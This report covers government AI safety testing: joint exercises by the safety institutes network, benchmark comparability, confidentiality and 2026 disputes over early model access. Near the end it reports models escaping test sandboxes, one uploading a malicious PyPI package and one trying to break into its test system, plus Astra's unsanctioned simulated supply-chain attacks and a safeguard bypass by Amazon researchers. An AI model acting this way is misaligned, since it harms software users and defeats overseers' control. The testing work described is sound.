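The Network presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the main part, which tested safeguards. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models with downloadable weights, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Another language model graded each answer as acceptable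 or not, and then human speakers of the language graded it the same way. The human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%.

The automated grader disagreed with the humans about 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, and the disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, which the grader often accepted. Two governments that relied on the same grader would therefore be more likely to miss the same harmful answers.

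Human annotators also disagreed with each other. Vij and colleagues found that when an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different marks, the content differed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, the annotators had judged similar content differently. For example, the models gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection, but the English annotator thought the answer too vague to act on, while the French annotator thought it detailed enough. One Korean reviewer changed their mind on a second reading.

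The exercise could not measure such differences very precisely, because the results came from a single run in each language and most languages had few annotators. The Japanese team also noted that annotators could see the automated grade and which model had produced an answer, and recommended hiding both in future.

Britain led a smaller part on hacking. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that Britain ran Mistral Large on the 40 tasks of a public benchmark, Cybench, in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each. Britain also ran 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark ten times each. This time the members agreed on their prompts beforehand and used the same software, which saved some of the work of reconciling results afterwards. Britain's use of the French benchmark is also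 a useful precedent, because it shows that one institute can run another's private test.

#### The agent exercise of 2025

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest. In one part, led by Singapore, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as creating a fake identity. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. Human annotators passed the larger model on about 46% of tasks and the smaller one on about 23%. Two other models served as automated judges and disagreed with the humans about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

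Disagreement was greater than in the multilingual exercise, though the models and tasks were different. An agent takes many steps, and any of them might be unsafe. When an agent started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question, the human annotators marked it as a fail because it had partly complied, but some of the automated judges marked it as a pass. The annotators also found some tasks ambiguous. For instance, they had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and countries with different privacy laws could reasonably give different answers. Annotators also differed in how readily they marked a case "not applicable" when unsure.

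In the other part, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two more models on Cybench and on Intercode's 79 puzzles. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The teams began with common settings, including ten attempts at each task, then changed one setting at a time to see its effect.

Most of the changes mattered less than the teams expected. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect on the success rate. Doubling the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments) brought almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, harmed one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, the better model solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles but only 10.5% of the Cybench tasks, although both benchmarks measure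 hacking ability. A government told only that "the model succeeded at 10% of hacking tasks" would therefore learn very little.

The number of attempts can also change a result. One model had mixed results on 57% of the Intercode puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model did so on 49%. An institute that counts a puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds could therefore report a score tens of points higher than an institute that allows only one attempt.

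Faults in the test computers were another source of error. Keyword searches found signs of them in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Most of these tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults did not necessarily cause the failures. But they affected the two models unequally, which could make one look weaker than it was.

In the pilot, small differences in method moved scores by five to ten points, but in the agent exercise, several larger changes had little effect. This is probably because a setting's importance depends on the model and the test. If so, no fixed list of settings would guarantee comparable results, and testers would have to check which settings matter for each new model.

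The pilot is also the best evidence on how far separate testers agree, because three institutes each ran the same tests. In the later exercises, members mostly divided up the work on one shared test. Japan and Australia repeated part of the multilingual exercise on their own systems, but with the same questions and settings. None of the three exercises compared results from several institutes that each tested a model in its own way. The full reports of both 2025 exercises name nine participants. The US centre, the obvious lead tester, is not among them, although it helped to analyse the hacking results in the first of the two.

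### What the Network agreed in 2026

Members met in San Diego in late 2025 to turn these lessons into common practice. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, which the AI Security Institute sets out. A tester should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- report its methods so that others could repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its ordinary performance, and prepare the test accordingly
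- check the quality of the results, even when short of resources
- describe each test separately
- state the main findings in terms that a non-specialist can understand
- give the uncertainty in the results and make the test realistic
- consider other languages and cultures

Following these principles would have prevented some of the confusion in the pilot, but they are very general. Two institutes could follow all eight and still give a model different numbers of attempts, prepare their prompts with different amounts of care, and report scores ten points apart. The agreement would help a reader see why the scores differ.

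The members left five questions open. These included whether every test needs a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to harm, what testers should do first when resources are short, and how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it. Another was what information testers should share, which involves confidentiality.

The fifth question was how flexible a template for test reports should be. A standard form would let one government compare another's results with its own, but a form that suits a set of multiple-choice questions may not suit two weeks of attempts to break a safeguard. ISED thinks templates should become more common, but that rigid ones could limit innovation or encourage people to game them. It wants every report, whatever its format, to state the test's purpose and methods, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of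 interest.

ISED also wants almost every result to come with a confidence interval, a range for how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions. If a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, the 95% range is about 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better. Likewise, if two governments test the same model and get 83 and 87, the difference may be due to chance.

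#### The July best-practice document

The Network's July 2026 guidance on automated tests is more specific and gives particular attention to comparability. It treats scoring separately from prompts and settings. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and the same graders, because otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect a difference in marking. Prompts and settings need not always be identical. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a tester who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to it.

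Much of the advice would make a result easier for another institute to check. Testers should keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs, the model version, the company that served it, the version of the test code and all the settings. They should run each question several times and check a sample of automated grades against human ones. They should also tune their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another. Using the same questions for both may inflate the score, and the Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes.

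NAAIMES advises testers to compare early results with the developer's scores or other published ones before running a full test, and to investigate any large gap. This is a good way to find a broken set-up, and it might have alerted Singapore to its problem in the pilot. But a tester who keeps adjusting a test until the results match the developer's will also reproduce the developer's mistakes. The check is safer if the tester looks just as hard for errors when the scores agree.

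The document's narrow scope limits its use for testing before a launch. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, assessments by human experts, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It is written for testers who use existing tests, so it gives no advice on writing new ones. It therefore covers, at most, the first tier of the UK institute's three-tier scheme.

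These omissions are deliberate. The Network wrote the guidance for current and future outside testers, and expected automated tests to be among the first that new testers run. The AI Security Institute says the Network plans to work on agents next. The science is also young. The July document builds on draft American guidance for automated tests, and NIST described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" when it asked for comments on that draft.

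### Using another tester's result without repeating the test

The July document's definition of comparability covers comparisons between models, versions of a model and points in time, but not between testers. Comparisons between testers matter most to a government that wants to rely on another's work.

Suppose South Korea receives an American report that a new model gives no serious help with cyberattacks. Korea would need to know which snapshot the Americans tested, whether its safeguards were on, how long they had to test it, how many attempts they allowed and how hard they worked on the prompts. A report that followed the Network's advice would contain most of this, if the developer allowed the Americans to pass it on. But the advice is voluntary, and the Network does not inspect its members' testing the way an accreditation body inspects a laboratory. Korea would also have to work out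 for itself what counts as "serious" help.

A government can use another government's report of a flaw much more easily than a report that no flaw was found. If the Americans report a prompt that defeats the safeguards, Korea can try it as soon as it has access to the model, and if the prompt works, the finding is confirmed. If the Americans report that they found nothing, the model may be safe, or the testers may have had too little time, a faulty test computer or the wrong approach. Korea can tell which explanation is right only by examining the work closely or repeating part of it.

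The most useful missing evidence is a measure of how much skilled testers' findings differ when they work separately. The Network could get it from an exercise on a released model. Two institutes would each spend a week looking for ways round the safeguards, using their own methods and without talking to each other, and then compare lists. The overlap would also let them estimate how many weaknesses both had missed, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one institute found 12 weaknesses and the other 10, with six on both lists, making 16 in all. The second institute found six of the first one's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all weaknesses. Its 10 would then imply a total of about 20, leaving four that neither had found.

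The estimate assumes that the two searches are unrelated. If the institutes shared tools and habits, their lists would overlap more, and the estimate of what they had both missed would be too low.

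## How confidentiality changes as more governments get access

Two institutes can compare the weaknesses they found in a model only if each is free to show its list to the other, and often neither is. A list of ways around a model's safeguards would help an attacker, and the developer may have made secrecy a condition of access. Each additional government adds people who could leak such material and gives developers and other governments a reason to share less, which makes the testing worse.

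### Who owns which secrets

In a pre-release test, some secrets belong to the developer and others to governments. A tester working through a remote interface holds only some of them.

| Secret | Owner | What a remote tester holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer | Nothing |
| Reduced-safeguard version | Developer | A login, but no copy |
| Launch date | Developer | Usually an approximate date |
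| Unreleased abilities | Developer | Its own results and any documents from the developer |
| Question sets | The government that wrote them | Its own questions |
| Classified knowledge of weapons and attackers | The government that gathered it | Its own knowledge and whatever allies have passed on |
| Unpatched software flaws | Whoever has found them | Flaws it already knew about, and any the model finds during the test |

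A leak of the weights would do the most damage. Anyone with a copy could run the model without permission and train away its safeguards, and the developer could not take the copy back. A stolen login for a version with reduced safeguards is also dangerous, but the developer can cancel it. A launch date only needs to stay secret until the launch.

A test can also create new secrets, because hacking tests often use real software. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far the model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. A model that does this well might also find flaws that nobody has reported. Until the software's maker fixes such a flaw, the tester has a way to attack everyone who uses the software.

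Remote access protects the developer better than it protects the tester. The tester never receives the weights, but the tester's questions go to the developer's servers. The developer may promise to keep no record of them, but the tester can't easily check, and a promise is unlikely to be enough for classified questions about nuclear weapons. Software that runs computations on data without revealing it may eventually help. NIST lists a research agreement between the US centre and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops this kind of software.

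### The chance of a leak

Suppose each tester has the same chance, *q*, of leaking a secret about a model before its launch, and one tester's leak has no bearing on another's. Each tester keeps the secret with probability 1 − *q*, so all *n* testers keep it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

*P*(leak) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each tester has a 1% chance of leaking something at each launch, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with two testers and about 9.6% with ten. For a developer that launches five models a year, the chance of at least one leak during the year is 9.6% with two testers and nearly 40% with ten.

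The 1% is only an illustration, and the formula is misleading in several ways. It assumes that all testers are equally secure, but one careless tester can account for most of the risk. If nine governments each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and a tenth has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 5.9%, compared with about 0.9% without the tenth. A developer should therefore worry more about which governments have access than about how many.

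Leaks are not independent either. Several institutes may use the same software, and a thief who finds a security flaw in it could steal from all of them at once. Suppose half of each tester's 1% risk comes from an event that would hit all ten together. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5.4% instead of 9.6%, because many of the leaks would happen together. But a larger group may also be less careful. If only two governments know a launch date and a newspaper prints it, the developer can probably work out who talked. With ten governments it may not be able to, so staff have less reason to fear getting caught, and *q* may rise with *n*.

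The formula also treats all leaks as equal. Testers with remote access have no copy of the weights to leak, although each extra connection gives attackers another possible way into the developer's systems. The developer's staff, private evaluators and early customers may also know some of the same secrets. If those people together already have a 20% chance of leaking one, adding ten governments with a 1% chance each raises the total to about 28%.

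### Three tiers of information

The damage from a leak depends heavily on what leaks, so governments can decide separately how to handle each kind of information. Thurnherr does this for the British and American institutes, asking whether sharing each kind would build trust, skills or agreement in the Network. Thurnherr weighs those benefits against the risks that the information is a company's property and that a leak would help someone misuse AI or build more capable systems.

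| Tier | Default | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share with the whole Network | Lessons about running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Unfinished research, detailed test methods, forecasts of AI abilities, pre-release results shared after release |
| "High Trust" | Do not share with the Network | Access to unreleased models, pre-release results shared before release, weights and other proprietary information, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

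Thurnherr puts unreleased models and early results in the most restricted tier for commercial and strategic reasons. A competitor could learn from a leaked result what a new model can do while there is still time to respond, and a rival state could use it to catch up. After a leak, the developer might give the institute less information, which would be serious for the British and American institutes because they depend on companies' goodwill.

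After the release, the same results move down to the middle tier. Competitors can now use the model and test it themselves, so the results reveal much less. Thurnherr does not move them to the lowest tier, because the institute can still damage its relations with the developer by sharing a detailed report without asking.

Test results do not always stop being sensitive when a model is released. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos only to a limited group of companies and organisations. Most competitors still could not test it after that launch, so results about it would have stayed sensitive until a public version with extra safeguards came out in June 2026. A government that has to wait until after the launch for results can still warn its banks and power stations, but it has missed the chance to have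 a weak safeguard repaired before the launch.

Thurnherr says institutes could share "High Trust" information with individual trusted allies. This fits the arrangement between Britain and the United States but would exclude most of the Network. The tiers are provisional, though, and Thurnherr expects companies' goodwill to matter less if institutes gain legal powers to demand information. The European Commission has had such powers since August 2026, so it has less reason than Britain to fear offending a developer.

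### Openness with exceptions

In February 2026, network members listed several open questions, including what testers should share. According to the AI Security Institute, they thought the conflict between openness and safety probably mattered less for harmless abilities, such as those measured by public benchmarks. Canada's institute took up the question in July. In its post, ISED argues that testers should be as open as possible by default, because readers who don't know how a test worked cannot judge the result, repeat the test or safely base a decision on it.

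Its exceptions, which it calls selective disclosure, cover dangerous question sets, methods for defeating safeguards, and questions that would lose their value if they got into a model's training data. ISED thinks testers must withhold a large proportion of this last group, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar training material.

How much a tester reveals should also depend on the reader. ISED would give the public enough to understand a result, but nothing that helps an attacker. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to repair it. Under suitable controls, trusted bodies could receive sensitive material, including methods for getting past a model's safeguards. ISED counts the members of the Network among these bodies. When testers must withhold a question set, they can still explain how they wrote and checked it, describe its contents in general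 terms and perhaps make up some harmless examples.

ISED and Thurnherr mostly discuss different secrets, which helps explain why ISED sounds much more open. ISED's exceptions to openness protect the tests and the public. Its post does not discuss launch dates or the commercial value of unreleased abilities, which are a large part of Thurnherr's case for secrecy. A tester could follow both by publishing its methods early and holding back its results until the launch. They disagree about sharing methods for defeating safeguards. ISED would allow sharing these with Network members, while Thurnherr would decide case by case because a leak could help attackers.

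### The American retreat from publication

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the US centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect. The centre would keep testing models internally, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

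Later accounts support the report but add little independent evidence. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary to justify blocking the reports (Khanna, 2026). Both letters rely on press coverage. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* states as fact that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June. The White House does not appear to have confirmed or denied the order. It probably exists, but its exact scope is unclear.

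The centre continued to publish some work after the June order, although an Associated Press story said in November that it had stopped publishing its research. NIST's news list includes later reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and advice on handling security incidents. In July the centre and the UK institute published a joint assessment of a third Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on NIST's draft guidance for uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

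The last report on the list devoted to an American model covers a joint test with Britain from late 2024, so the gap in reporting began before the June order. Other governments can still read the centre's reports on its methods and on Chinese models, but not its findings on the American models they most want to test.

#### Results that partners cannot read

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), adds a layer of formal secrecy. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop "a classified benchmarking process" for hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate",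 but the order does not mention sharing them with foreign governments. The classified process covers only hacking, so results in biology would need some other reason for secrecy.

The rules for submitting models are also hard to find out. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the framework for companies is unclassified but unpublished, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Allies outside the process can therefore only guess how it works (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In August it was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a "trusted partner" with early access to models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but officials then declined to produce key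 documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Suppose the Americans tell South Korea only that a new model is below their threshold, without saying where the threshold is. The NSA might have set it with well-defended American networks in mind, so a model below it could still break into a small Korean hospital's network. Even if Korea received the classified details, it might be unable to share them with hospitals, because most hospital staff lack security clearance.

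Classification could also divide the Network. Britain, Canada and Australia exchange intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, so they are more likely to see classified results than Kenya or Singapore. Separately, Hickok (2026) predicts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that governments outside the United States may also object if their own developers submit a model to an American intelligence agency.

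There is a good reason for some of the secrecy. Detailed hacking benchmarks could show attackers how to assess and improve their own systems, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. These risks are a reason to hide the questions and perhaps the exact threshold. They are a much weaker reason to hide which version of a model the testers used, how many attempts they allowed or how uncertain the result is, which are the details a partner government needs first.

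### What each safeguard costs in test quality

#### Remote access

The Kimi K3 assessment illustrates how remote access can limit testing. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their results on 23 July. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall ability came from one benchmark, ExploitBench, and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests once it could download the weights.

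Remote access limits testers less when the developer helps. For the same assessment, the testers used closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, and they had results from more tasks in more areas. Even then, remote testers cannot examine a model's internal workings without special tools, and they have to take the developer's word for which version they are testing.

#### Secure rooms

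A secure room lets people see or use material that they are not allowed to take away. The White House did something similar at a meeting in early August, when it showed companies its framework but did not let them scan or photograph the document. They have since relied essentially on memory, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September.

A secure room would restrict testers more than readers. Testers might not be allowed to bring in their own software or take out their records. Other institutes could not then search those records for faulty test computers or grading mistakes, and the Network found many of the errors in its joint exercises through such searches. When access lasts only a week, a team flying from Nairobi to California could also lose two of its seven days to travel.

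The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors in the classified process. It argues that the extra time and resources this would take are manageable because the centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and defence contracts. A new institute in another country might not have any of these.

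#### Cleared staff

Requiring security clearance makes it safer to share secrets, but it shrinks an already small pool of specialists. Each government also clears its own staff and may not accept another country's clearance without an agreement.

Mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected when fewer people can read a result. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without outside experts to catch its errors. People who could fix a problem may also be unable to read about it. Hickok suggests that some of a model's developers may not learn how it scored because they lack clearance.

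#### Summaries in place of raw results

A summary can keep dangerous prompts and commercial details from a partner, but it may also hide the most important finding. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers asked the model to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, but a partner who saw only the averages might conclude that it could get only about halfway. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who let it try ten times would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to establish the exact rate, and the simulated network had no active defenders. NIST still concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it has initial access.

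Summaries also make flaws harder to confirm, because a summary that is safe to share leaves out the prompt a partner would need to reproduce them. ISED's general descriptions and made-up examples would help the partner judge the quality of the test, but not repeat it.

#### Developer consent

Asking the developer before passing a result to partners protects the relationship on which voluntary access depends, but it takes time and can mislead those partners. Suppose an institute completes 100 tests and finds serious problems in 20. If the developer agrees to share 90% of the clean results but only half of the bad ones, partners see 72 clean results and ten bad ones. The rate of serious problems then appears to be about 12% instead of 20%, even though every report they receive is accurate.

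The institute can reduce this bias by settling the terms before anyone knows the results. The contract could allow the institute to send a fixed set of details to named governments after every test, and give the developer a few days to remove trade secrets. Medicines regulators already have standing confidentiality agreements with one another. For AI, the developer's consent may not be enough, because its home government can intervene. In June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to disable a new model on security grounds, according to Sy and Hudgins in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

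## Who got access first in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released several models that were unusually good at hacking, and governments outside the United States were eager to test them. Access extended beyond the American and British testers only after months of negotiation, and in June the US government showed that it could cut off foreign governments altogether. The table shows when the UK institute and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to the main models.

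| Model | First release in 2026 | UK institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | tested it in April | no access by the end of May |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | before launch | testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | not before launch | no access by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | before launch | testing it by 10 September |
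| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | unclear | unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | results published 1 December, start of access unclear | unclear |

### Britain tests while Brussels asks

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said the model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave the model only to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that would use it to fix their own software. The UK institute published its test results the same month. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web.

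The European Commission had no access. Lucilla Sioli, the director of its AI Office, told a European Parliament hearing on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic had declined to meet members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. That month, 30 members from six political groups wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access.

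In May, George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new OpenAI model that could find security flaws. LaCasse describes this as competitors positioning themselves as alternatives to Anthropic. Some officials were calmer about the delay. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that companies were already repairing their systems with less sophisticated models.

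Anthropic has not explained why it gave the UK institute access first. It had already worked with the institute on several launches and could expect useful results within days. The Commission had no comparable record, and some AI Office officials reportedly thought their office was understaffed. The Commission also could not yet compel companies to provide access. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said only that it would ensure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August.

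Anthropic agreed before then. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. ENISA would therefore get Mythos by the same route as the companies in the project, two months after the British published their results.

### The June order and the export ban

In his executive order of 2 June, which set up the classified hacking benchmarks, President Trump also told agencies to design a voluntary review of new models. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access.

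In the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", not just before general release. The order therefore gives the US government access first, the partners it has helped to choose second and everyone else last. It makes no separate provision for foreign testing institutes. At best, officials and the developer might agree to count one as a trusted partner.

Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the cut to lobbying. The final order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts. The law firm Wilson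 Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor sees export controls as another limit on how voluntary the order is. The order does not mention them, but a model with hacking abilities strong enough to be "covered" would be a strong candidate for them.

Ten days after the order, the government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Only Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, went on general sale. The US government, the UK institute and private testers had tried to break the models' safeguards before the launch. According to Quartz, Anthropic said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to give many kinds of dangerous help.

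On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Officials acted after learning how Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had persuaded the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the conclusion, later argued that this revealed no special danger. It found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the ban kept foreigners from using Fable 5 because of a capability they could already get from other models.

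The ban also hindered testing because it covered foreign nationals, including the British staff who had not yet finished their work on Fable 5's safeguards. The US centre could test the filter that Anthropic trained in response to Amazon's report, but the British staff could not legally have done so while the ban lasted.

The government relaxed the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. But ENISA still had no access. The Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

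The formal ban was over by then, so something else was holding up ENISA's access. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners. OpenAI was in a similar position, having released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in late June, reportedly at the government's request. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

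### How the EU got in

When its new legal powers began on 2 August, the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. On 10 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

ENISA had Astra within about a week of OpenAI releasing it on 3 September. ENISA got Mythos 5 more than three months after Anthropic agreed in principle to give it access, and five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos. By then, Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

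OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. ENISA got access quickly, but unless it received a version with weaker safeguards, it may have had little more than any subscriber would soon get. It did not test the model before the first release.

It is also unclear how much the new legal powers helped. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 within 39 days of the powers taking effect, and a developer that expects a regulator to compel access may prefer to agree first. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and the export ban had interrupted it. The Next Web points out that the Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement. ENISA is also separate from the AI Office, which carries out evaluations under the Act and began enforcement with a team of 36.

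The law has two weaknesses as a means of getting access to unreleased models. First, Sioli said Anthropic must accept her office's jurisdiction to operate in the EU, so a developer may be able to keep a model outside the Commission's jurisdiction for a while by launching it only in the United States. Second, the law could conflict with US law. If the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 during the US export ban, Anthropic could have complied only by violating the ban. An EU fine would have given Anthropic a reason to lobby for an exemption but would not have entitled it to one.

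### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the UK institute access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The American non-profit METR did get early access. Fable 5.1 went on general sale the same day, but its stronger safeguards could have hidden much of what the model can do.

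Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. The company said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

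On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment when Reuters asked them (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Meanwhile, the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

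Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a 17-day lapse, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap for Anthropic's models was longer, at 40 days from the release of Mythos 5.1 to the reported reversal. It is unclear whether the institute received Mythos 5.1 afterwards.

#### The American case

A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

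Early access matters for security because a model that can find unknown flaws in common software gives an advantage to whoever uses it first. OpenAI says that in one of its own tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while attacking Chrome's V8 engine. A government that learns of such flaws early can protect its networks before attackers have a similar model. The June order also created a clearinghouse where agencies and companies check newly discovered flaws and distribute fixes.

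Hacking tests can cause harm. On 9 September, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be cut off from it. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Each additional institute that runs such tests adds another set-up that could fail.

These risks are a better reason to delay access for customers than for the UK institute. The institute never holds the weights, and developers had trusted it with earlier models. British government computers also run much of the same software as American ones. If only the US government can look for flaws in that software for a month, Britain has to wait for it or the software's maker to pass on what Britain needs to know. The risk of a failed test applies to American testers too, and it is not the reason the official gave.

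#### The British and European case

British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist to fall in line with the administration. But in public, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and that no country could tackle these risks alone. In July, after the export ban, Chatham House had argued that keeping foreign institutes and allies away from these models weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis, such as a financial crash, without making the United States better prepared for one.

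The UK AI Security Institute's work on Astra shows what a government could miss under such a restriction. OpenAI had given its models hacking tasks and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding test system instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The UK institute also tested Astra before its release, in simulated hacking evaluations with the model's cyber filters off. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The scenarios differed, so both results can be correct. But a government that saw only OpenAI's result would have thought Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in this respect, and the UK result suggests that this depends on the situation.

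#### Was voluntary access always fragile?

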